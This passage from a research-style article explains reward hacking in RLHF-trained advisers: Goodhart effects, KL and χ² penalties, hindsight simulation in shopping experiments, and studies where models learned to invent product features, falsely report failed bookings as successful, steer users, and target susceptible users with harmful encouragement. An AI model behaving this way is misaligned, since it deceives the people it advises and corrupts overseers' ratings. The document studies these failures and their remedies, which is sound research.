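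|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third answer is the least acceptable but has the highest reward. Before training, average acceptability is 0.743. Gans shows that it falls to 0.4 as τ approaches zero, and the formula gives the values in between:

| KL penalty (τ) | Frequency of the third answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
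|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Moderate training helps because it mostly replaces the second answer with the first. Stronger training replaces the first answer with the third, which the starting model almost never gave. Average reward rises at every step, so it can't be used to detect when further training starts to make the answers worse. In experiments with real reward models, answer quality also rose and then fell.

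### Which proxies allow reward hacking?

Researchers often call such failures reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the score on the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning that room alone than by cleaning the other two, and the owner loses a point. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, switching to different rooms never raises the proxy while lowering the owner's true reward, so this proxy is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen.

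That changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only one day in ten, scores 0.1 on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks a nearly idle robot above a useful one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, when a system can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two measures gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. Language models work with probabilities, so a learned reward model is almost certainly hackable.

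A hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked during training. The definition includes policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which won't solve climate change by accident. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It also gives developers little help in choosing between two reward models, since both will almost certainly be hackable.

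*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The definition requires only that the proxy correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions produced by a base policy, such as the language model before RLHF. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. In one simulation from *Correlated Proxies*, average speed is a proxy for short commutes, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. But self-driving cars that maximise average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

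Gans's example also meets this definition. Reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 under the starting model, but maximising the reward cuts acceptability almost in half.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. If ρ is the correlation under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

where each gain is in standard deviations under the base policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved. For single answers, it is the average ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, taken over answers from the new policy, minus one. With τ at 0.05 in Gans's example, the bound guarantees that acceptability rises by at least 0.08, and the actual rise is 0.11. If the model always gives the third answer, χ² is 49 and the bound is negative, so it guarantees no improvement. The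 KL divergence is only 3.9 in that case, because it grows much more slowly than χ² as a rare answer becomes common. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ² instead.

They tested this in five settings. One was a simulator in which a policy gives insulin to people with diabetes and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. On a scale where higher is better, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6, and training on the proxy without a penalty reduced it to −599. Penalising changes to individual dosing decisions did not improve on the base policy, because small changes in dose added up to very different glucose levels. Penalising changes in the overall pattern of glucose levels and doses raised the true reward to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

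In RLHF, the χ² penalty had a small advantage over the usual KL penalty. The score, measured by a larger reward model used in place of the true reward, was 16.4 before training, 9.2 after training without a penalty, 16.8 with KL and 16.9 with χ². For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising individual choices is the same as penalising the overall pattern of behaviour. The two could differ for an adviser that talks to someone over many turns, since slight changes to each reply may lead to a very different conversation.

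In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy against the worst true reward consistent with its correlation with the proxy. In their experiments, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But the correlation contains no information about answers the base policy never gives, so neither method's guarantee covers those answers.

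### Rare answers with extreme scores

A KL penalty limits how often a model gives unusual answers but not how highly the reward model can score them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty is therefore ineffective when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

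Suppose the reward model overrates certain strange answers, and the starting model's chance of giving an answer that scores above t is 1/t². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. If training raises their frequency to 1%, average reward increases by about 10 or more, but the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08. The model could get the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 by giving answers that score above a million 0.001% of the time. Nearly all of its answers would be the same as before, so real value would hardly change. If scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, raising the frequency of scores above 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

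Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed and real value isn't, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no more real value. They call this failure to improve "catastrophic Goodhart", but the theorem doesn't imply that the model does damage. If errors and real value are instead both light-tailed and independent, and real value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises real value without limit.

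They examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, to see which case applies in practice. The medium-sized model's scores for 16,000 chatbot texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise average reward by less than 0.03.

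This is moderately good news. The scores suggest the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because a score combines error with real value. Even with heavy tails, training might not find the worthless policies, which are only some of the high-scoring ones. However, Kwa and colleagues think errors and real value probably aren't independent in practice, so their positive result may not apply either. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF has worked as well as it has.

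### When a proxy stays safe

The strength of Goodhart's law also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a proxy as the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, they find only a very weak form of the law, as in the best-of-100 example. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the law is strong, and among the highest-scoring options, those with higher scores tend to have lower real value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form and drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. That assumption is doubtful for advice, since a sentence used for flattery can't also carry honest content.

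Light-tailed errors are therefore not enough to make a proxy safe, and neither is a cap on the reward. A cap would prevent the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, but the proxy in the flattery example still fails even though its rating never exceeds 20.

Small errors can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that when a system maximises its average reward over a long period, even a slight reward for an intermediate step can keep it at that step. For the nurse, learning about the clinic is a step towards a good decision. Suppose her adviser received a small reward for each useful fact and a much larger one for a good decision, but had to wait a long time after the decision for its next reward. It could get a higher average reward by supplying facts indefinitely.

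A proxy is more dependable when it has to rank fewer policies correctly. To choose between two finished versions of an adviser, developers only need ratings that rank those two correctly. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, but a given set of ratings may not be one. Training searches a much larger set of policies, so ratings that are good enough for choosing between two versions may be a poor training target.

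Developers can also limit how hard they optimise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several earlier proposals for doing this. In Gans's example, stopping at a τ of 0.05 would have kept nearly all the benefit. But the right stopping point depends on real value, which can't be determined from the reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before anyone relies on it. A hospital can do this for a sepsis score by following up its patients. Developers rarely have comparable records of what happened to people who asked whether to change jobs, so they should be more cautious about optimising ratings of such advice.

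## Ratings given before and after the outcome is known

Besides limiting optimisation pressure, developers can try to improve the rating itself by waiting until the rater knows how the decision turned out. The nurse's rating on the evening she reads the advice is foresight feedback, which depends on her guess about the clinic. Her rating a year later, when she knows the outcome, is hindsight feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two as training signals. Training on foresight feedback raised ratings while users made worse decisions. Hindsight feedback largely prevented this, even though a language model simulated the outcomes.

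An earlier workshop version of *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) emphasised the benefit of simply delaying feedback. But delay is expensive, and it would be hard to justify letting people act on harmful advice so that a model can learn from their ratings. The full study, which Liang and colleagues published in July 2026 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, therefore shows raters a simulated outcome.

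### Foresight value and hindsight value

In the study's model, the user talks to the adviser until step k and then acts for N more steps. The user's utility is

U = sum of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ), for t from k to k + N

where:

- s_t is the state of the world at step t, including facts the user can't see, such as a television's true resolution;
- a_t is what the user does;
- θ stands for the user's preferences, which the adviser doesn't know at the start;
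- r is how good that step is for someone with those preferences;
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

The conversation leaves the user in an internal state z, which includes their beliefs and may include their mood. Let EU(s, z) be their expected utility if the world is really in state s and they act on the basis of z. Foresight value and hindsight value both average this quantity, but over different beliefs about the world:

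foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b is the user's or rater's belief after the conversation. P is the belief of a world model, which predicts what will happen, and w is that model's internal state.

Foresight value is how well the user expects things to go. Hindsight value is how well they will go according to the world model, given what the user will do. The user's state z appears twice in the first formula because the conversation affects both the user's actions and their prediction of the results. In the second formula, the conversation affects only their actions. If the world model were accurate, hindsight value would equal the user's true expected utility, but it would still leave out effects on other people.

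### How a prediction rewards exaggeration

Suppose a shop has one television left, and a customer needs one with 8K resolution. A television with 8K is worth 1 to her, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The listing doesn't give the resolution, and 20% of similar televisions have 8K.

Suppose a customer gains 1 if she buys a television that has 8K resolution and loses 1 if she buys one that doesn't. An honest adviser tells her that the resolution isn't listed. She correctly puts the chance of 8K at 20%, so she expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 from buying. She doesn't buy it and gets 0. If the adviser instead makes up a claim that the television has 8K, her estimate rises to 90%, so she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and buys it. If she rates the conversation by the result she expects, the made-up claim scores 0.8 higher than the honest answer. The reward model learns to score such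 claims highly, and training makes them more common, even though customers who believe them lose 0.6 on average.

The exaggeration does damage only when it leads the customer to a worse decision. Liang and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "positive illusion", which means inventing or exaggerating an option's good points and omitting or playing down its bad ones. The rater may have read the whole conversation and be missing only the outcome of the decision.

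### Simulating the outcome

Hindsight simulation adds two steps between the advice and the rating:

1. The adviser answers the user's questions.
2. A real or simulated user makes a decision, such as buying a television.
3. A world model simulates what follows, for instance whether the television has the feature the user needed.
4. A human or AI rater, who knows both the conversation and the simulated outcome, gives a rating or picks the better of two interactions.

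Developers then train on these judgments with the usual methods, such as PPO or DPO.

Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an imperfect world model, including the adviser's own. If the world model doesn't see the conversation, nothing the adviser tells the user can change the model's errors, so the adviser has no incentive to distort the prediction. The television example shows how far this argument goes:

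| Basis of the rating | Honest answer, no purchase | False claim, purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own prediction | 0 | 0.8 |
| True chance of 8K, 20% | 0 | −0.6 |
| World model that puts the chance at 40% | 0 | −0.2 |
| World model that puts the chance at 60% | 0 | 0.2 |

The honest answer still gets the higher rating if the world model doubles the true chance, but the false claim does if the model triples it. The adviser can't change the 60% by talking, but it can persuade the customer to make a purchase that the world model wrongly predicts will go well. Independence therefore removes the incentive to inflate the prediction behind the rating, but an incentive to mislead can remain wherever the world model is wrong enough to reverse the ranking of two decisions.

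The study's main theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how far ahead the rater can see. It assumes that raters choose between two interactions in the same probabilistic way as in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, after seeing N steps of what followed each one. The steps they haven't seen can change the difference in total reward by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

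With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 if the rater sees nothing beyond the conversation, 3.1 if they see ten further steps, and 0.05 if they see fifty. The more steps the rater sees, the closer their choices come to those of someone who sees everything that follows. The theorem assumes that what the rater sees is true.

### What the method assumes

The argument for simulated hindsight depends on several conditions:

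- **Independence.** The adviser's words must affect the simulated outcome only through the user's decision. Developers can arrange this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.
- **Realistic behaviour.** Simulated users must respond to advice roughly as real users would.
- **Visibility.** The rater must see enough of the outcome to judge it, and must give it more weight than the adviser's manner, since they have read the conversation too.

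It is harder to keep a simulated user's judgment independent, because the simulated user has to read the conversation to decide. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) finds that changing what a simulated user experiences can also change the user's hidden traits, so that two versions of an experiment in effect draw on different populations. For example, an enthusiastic shopping adviser might lead the language model to play a more free-spending customer, and the adviser would then get credit for a difference in the customer. The paper recommends checking outcomes that the change shouldn't affect, and specifying the relevant traits when setting up each simulated user. Specifying the traits substantially reduced the unintended changes in them.

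Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with real people. In ten scenarios, 30 participants each dealt with the chatbots of two shops and chose the one they preferred. The simulated customer agreed with the majority's preference in all ten, and its actions, such as buying or leaving, matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging but limited, because a simulated customer with a true agreement rate of only 74% would still match all ten majorities about 5% of the time, and majority preferences don't show how much individuals differ.

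Evidence from real purchases is less favourable to simulation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in each conversation, a language model read the exchange so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model placed the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resistance to a decision to buy. For customers who went on to pay, the simulated messages were on average 0.09 steps closer to buying than the real ones. For those who didn't, they were 0.40 steps closer. Among these non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, while 21.9% of real messages showed the customer weighing up the purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest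 cut the average error to about a fifth of its original size, but hardly narrowed the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers.

Chen's result doesn't directly contradict the 95% match, because Chen measured the next message rather than the final decision and the simulator invented almost no purchases, but it does point to a gap in that check. The prompt in *RLHS* describes a customer who wants to buy something and has one absolute requirement, and the study gave its human participants similar goals. Chen argues that people with assigned goals can't show how a real customer's willingness to buy fades. An adviser trained on simulated customers may therefore learn little about the real customers it would put off.

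The choice of simulator also matters. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing only the model that simulated the user changed an AI agent's success rate on retail tasks by almost nine percentage points. A developer using hindsight simulation could repeat the comparison with several user simulators before trusting the result.

### The shopping experiments

The study covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each scenario offered three options, described by a price and eight features such as resolution or battery life. The chatbot could see the table of features, which sometimes left one unspecified. The customer saw at most the prices and had to ask about everything else. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the rater and served as the world model. For each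 setting, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for training and validation, and tested the results on 1,200 further scenarios.

They scored each decision by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. One of their scenarios has a customer who needs 8K resolution and would like to pay as little as possible. Television A costs $1,860 and C costs $1,438, and both have 8K. B costs $1,010 and its resolution isn't listed. If B turns out not to have 8K, the scores are:

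| Decision | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Buy C | 1,438 / 1,438 | 1 |
| Buy A | 1,438 / 1,860 | 0.77 |
| Buy nothing | Fixed by the rule | 0 |
| Buy B | Fixed by the rule | −1 |

The adviser trained on immediate feedback correctly told the simulated customer that A and C had 8K, then recommended B as the cheapest television with 8K. The customer bought B. The adviser trained with hindsight recommended C.

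The rule is easy to check, but it simplifies what matters to a customer. Buying an unsuitable television loses one point whether its price is $1,010 or $1,860. Leaving without a television scores 0 whether or not a good one was available, so an adviser that scared off a customer gets the same score as one that correctly told her that nothing in the shop would do.

For Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, average results after training were as follows, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

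| Training | Rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

After PPO on immediate feedback, the average rating was equivalent to 4.9 out of 5, but the average utility was −0.71, which means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement. The rating rose steadily during training as utility fell. The same pattern appeared in the restaurant and course settings with Llama-3-8B, and hindsight training improved utility in both.

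The bottom row of the table is the most direct test of the claim about imperfect world models. Llama-2-7B simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model, and using it lowered utility somewhat, but utility was still far higher than with immediate feedback. This supports the claim when the errors are moderate and the question is as simple as whether an item has a feature. Predicting what will happen to a clinic is much harder, and the errors could easily be large enough to reverse the ranking of two decisions.

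*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, examined what the chatbots told customers about the cheapest item in each scenario. The study varied what the chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted. When it had no information about the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had it 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggest that it had mostly kept track of the facts but had become less likely to report them.

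The follow-up also estimated how much different kinds of misleading language harmed customers. True but misleading statements were associated with a utility loss of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards, when they became the most harmful kind. Hindsight feedback can miss this harm, as it would with the overpriced laptop.

In one of the failures in *RLHS*, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but couldn't see the prices. Dishwashers A and B both had adjustable racks and cost $950 and $770, while the racks on C were unspecified. The adviser trained with hindsight mentioned only A, and the customer bought it. The outcome looked good because A met the requirement, but the purchase scored only 770/950, or 0.81, under the study's rule. The customer had no way to know about B.

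Liang and colleagues call this limited view "partial hindsight". They also tested "oracle hindsight", which reveals all the information, including what the customer would have got from the other options. Ratings then matched utility more closely. Real customers rarely learn how the other options would have turned out, so a simulator can show raters information they usually couldn't get by waiting for the real outcome.

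The training also affected performance on tasks unrelated to shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on hallucination tasks was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after RLHF on shopping and 0.50 after RLHS. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up content, accuracy on question answering fell from 0.57 to 0.50 with RLHF and was 0.58 with RLHS. These changes suggest that the models learned something that applies beyond shopping, although better benchmark scores don't show that people receive better advice.

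### Two hundred shoppers

The human study tested two versions of Llama-3-8B in the shopping setting, one trained by DPO on immediate feedback and the other by DPO on partial hindsight. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person used one of the two models in one of ten scenarios, with ten people for each combination.

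Participants received a requirement and a list of items whose features they couldn't see. They could ask about the feature or the price, or say they were ready to decide. The chatbot's replies were pre-written. After deciding, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing more. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, as a measure of regret.

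| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have judged the two models about equal, or slightly preferred the RLHF model, which was worse. After buyers learned what they had bought, the RLHF model's rating fell by more than a point, while the RLHS model's rating barely changed. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility for users of the RLHS model, but not for users of the RLHF model.

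Utility can only be −1, 0 or a positive number up to 1, so the averages and their standard deviations (0.87 and 0.60) imply that about half of the RLHF group and at most about 15% of the RLHS group bought something unsuitable. Because the study assigned people to the models at random, the 0.59 difference in average utility is a fair estimate of how the choice of training affected these purchases.

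It is less clear how well the estimate applies elsewhere. The reported p-value for utility, 4 × 10⁻⁸, is consistent with a test that treats the 100 people in each group as independent. But those people shared ten scenarios and a fixed set of replies, so the result is weaker evidence about new products than the p-value implies. Using pre-written replies kept the comparison controlled, but it prevented participants from challenging doubtful claims, which could have made the RLHF model look more harmful than it would be in practice. The chatbot also couldn't respond to participants' hesitation, which could have made the model look less harmful. Participants also weren't spending their own money.

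The second ratings may also miss bad advice given to participants who bought nothing. Leaving was the right decision when a scenario contained no suitable item, but in other scenarios a participant might have left a suitable television behind without ever finding out, and would have had no reason to lower their second rating. The published figures are compatible with up to about 45% of the RLHS group buying nothing, so its ratings may have stayed stable partly because these people learned nothing new. Training will hardly correct an adviser that is too discouraging if non-buyers learn equally little there. Oracle hindsight would help by showing non-buyers what they had missed.

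### Larger models and slower outcomes

No independent group appears to have replicated the study, and its advisers are much smaller and weaker than the assistants people use in late 2026. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as models do, because better world models will simulate outcomes more accurately. That is plausible, but a more capable adviser may also be better at finding decisions that the simulator overrates. The result for today's assistants therefore depends on whether the simulator's accuracy or the adviser's ability to exploit its errors improves faster, which we can't determine from experiments with two small models.

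Choosing a television also has an unusually quick and definite outcome. The nurse's decision has many stages, as she leaves the hospital, meets new colleagues and perhaps looks for another job when the clinic closes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query to a world model may not capture such a process, and they propose simulations that adapt to what the user does over time. They also suggest modelling individual preferences, since two people can value the same outcome differently. For the nurse, the simulator would need to account for how much she minds a longer commute and how likely the clinic is to survive.

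Real follow-up can replace some of this guesswork. Anderson and colleagues propose asking consenting users how things went, days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate an assistant, then train on them if they prove valid. They could compare whole conversations by how much regret users later reported, so they wouldn't have to decide which of the assistant's replies caused it. The users' answers would arrive slowly, and Anderson and colleagues accept that they can be sparse and biased.

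They also suggest a less demanding method: train a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part, and use the prediction as a reward. But this prediction is based on the conversation itself, so it lacks the independence that hindsight simulation relies on. An adviser trained against it could learn to produce conversations that look likely to end well, much as the advisers in *RLHS* learned to describe televisions in ways that made them seem worth buying.

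## Models that learn to mislead the person who rates them

A rating can rise because the advice got better or because the rater's judgement got worse, and training on ratings rewards both. If an invented figure for the clinic's profits makes an answer more convincing to the nurse, training makes such inventions more common, even if the model has no intention to deceive at the start. The model may still end up giving different advice to people who rate differently, as in the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

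### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training already made it behave well in nearly all their tests, and trained it on feedback from simulated users in four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
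|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Struggles with a habit such as gambling and wants approval for it | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, table or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Claim that the booking worked, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking, for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks and encourage it |
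| Political questions | Asks about a political topic in a way that reveals their own view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Each round of training had the same steps:

1. The model answers users in a batch of 160 opening situations for each type of scenario.
2. A second language model, playing the user, rates the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
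4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single good and bad examples instead of pairs, makes the first group more likely and the second less likely.
5. The updated model starts the next round, until ratings stop rising.

The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one case, a simulated pharmacist was considering selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets, and the trained model called this a temporary loan. The same training also made three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, much more harmful.

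The model found these strategies only through chance variation in its answers, because KTO has no other way to explore. Almost all of its answers before training were harmless, but some were slightly more indulgent than others, and those small differences were enough for training to start reinforcing the indulgence.

### Targeting a susceptible minority

Every user in those first experiments rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy conversations because many people would value an unwelcome truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user. Susceptible users rewarded encouragement, while the others gave sounder feedback. The model received background notes that described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

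Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could give opposite advice to two people whose notes differed only in their character traits.

The selection rule helps explain how so few users could have this effect. In a batch of 160 conversations, 2% is about three users. If all three users' conversations were among the ten rated highest, they would supply nearly a third of the thumbs-up examples. Training on only the best-rated conversations can therefore give a small group far more influence than its size suggests.

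A note calling a user gullible is an obvious cue, so Williams and colleagues also tested less obvious ones, with half the users susceptible. In one version, the only cue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the susceptible users even faster than before, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, there were no notes and both groups sent identical opening messages, so the model had to infer each user's group from the rest of the conversation. It still gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users, but with less to go on, it also gave them in 20% of conversations with the others, who hadn't rewarded such answers.

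### Why averages and standard tests missed it

If a model gives harmful advice to 2% of users and good advice to everyone else, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of containing no harmful advice. Average satisfaction will be high, because both groups like the advice they get. A test set without any of these susceptible users would show a harm rate of zero.

Williams and colleagues ran two published sycophancy tests and a toxic-language test on their trained models. The first sycophancy test measures whether a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user includes a guess. The second measures whether its comments on a poem, argument or solution are kinder when the user claims to like it or to have written it. Training often made no difference to the scores, even when every user in training was susceptible. It made no difference at all for the therapy model trained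 with 2% susceptible users.

The tests didn't cover the relevant situations, because quiz questions contain none of the cues that set off the behaviour, such as a gambler asking for permission or a traveller waiting for a ticket. The behaviour did extend beyond its original setting, since a model trained on action advice also lied about bookings. Williams and colleagues had more success when another model judged conversations drawn from the training situations. That model recognised open encouragement and political flattery but often missed subtler steering. Only the developer can run this check, because outsiders don't have the training situations.

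### Safety data and filtering

The most obvious remedy is to keep training the model to be harmless while it learns from users. Williams and colleagues added two standard safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. A developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was going away.

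They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of written principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

The filter failed in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, it caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking assistance, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but the model then learned to avoid bad ratings by asking whether the user really wanted to travel. The filter missed much of this steering, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors. Because a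 filter is an imperfect proxy for harm, training on the conversations it passes favours harms it can't detect. The steering is arguably worse than the false claims, because a user who is lied to about a booking soon discovers there is no ticket, while a user who is talked out of a trip may never suspect the assistant's role.

Reading the model's reasoning didn't settle whether it meant to deceive. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The model had learned to give this advice without writing out any reasoning, so the justifications may have been added after the fact. They call this motivated reasoning and caution that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

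### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Nobody has to be gullible to reward the booking assistant's lie, because the user can't see the failed booking. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what happened. Let G be the true value of an episode and G_obs the value that the evaluator expects, given what they saw. Then

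overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

They define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation** raises average overestimation and makes the policy look better.
- **Overjustification** lowers average underestimation but makes the true result worse.

In the paper's examples, an assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. To illustrate deceptive inflation, suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 5 and appears in the log. A failure is worth −1 if the assistant reports it, and −3 if it hides the error message and leaves the log empty. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, which would be worth 0, so they value an empty log at −0.6.

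| Assistant's behaviour | True average value | Value the user expects |
|---|---|---|
| Reports errors | 2 | 2 |
| Hides errors | 1 | 2.2 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on the user's judgement would favour hiding errors. But if the user put the chance of a hidden failure above one in three, reporting errors would look better to them. Lang and colleagues found this kind of switch in a simulation, exactly where their theory predicted.

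To see how overjustification arises, suppose another program installs reliably but silently. A silent success is worth 5 to the user, and a success with a long log is worth 4, because the user has to read the log. If the user thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, they value it at 2.5, so training favours the long log. A user who was over 80% sure that an empty log meant success would prefer it to the long one, but the assistant could then produce the same empty log by doing nothing. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. An adviser makes the same mistake if it lists every source it consulted when the user needed one sentence.

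They prove that the policy that looks best must show at least one of these two failures relative to the truly best policy. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, that the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and that the truly best policy doesn't look best. A policy's apparent value minus its true value always equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This difference is larger for a policy that looks better and is worse, so that policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

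Liang and colleagues point out that this problem differs from the one hindsight feedback addresses. Their shoppers could read the whole conversation but mispredicted what would follow, while Lang and colleagues' evaluators lack information about what has already happened. Showing raters the outcome helps with both problems only if it reveals the information the evaluators lacked.

Developers could also account for what evaluators believe when they see an empty log. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small tests by Lang and colleagues, while ordinary RLHF did so in none. But it requires knowing those beliefs, and sometimes even perfect knowledge of them leaves the evaluator's aims ambiguous. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that hand-written models of belief don't carry over to open-ended tasks.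 They instead train a monitor that reads everything the assistant did.

### When evaluators have the evidence but little time

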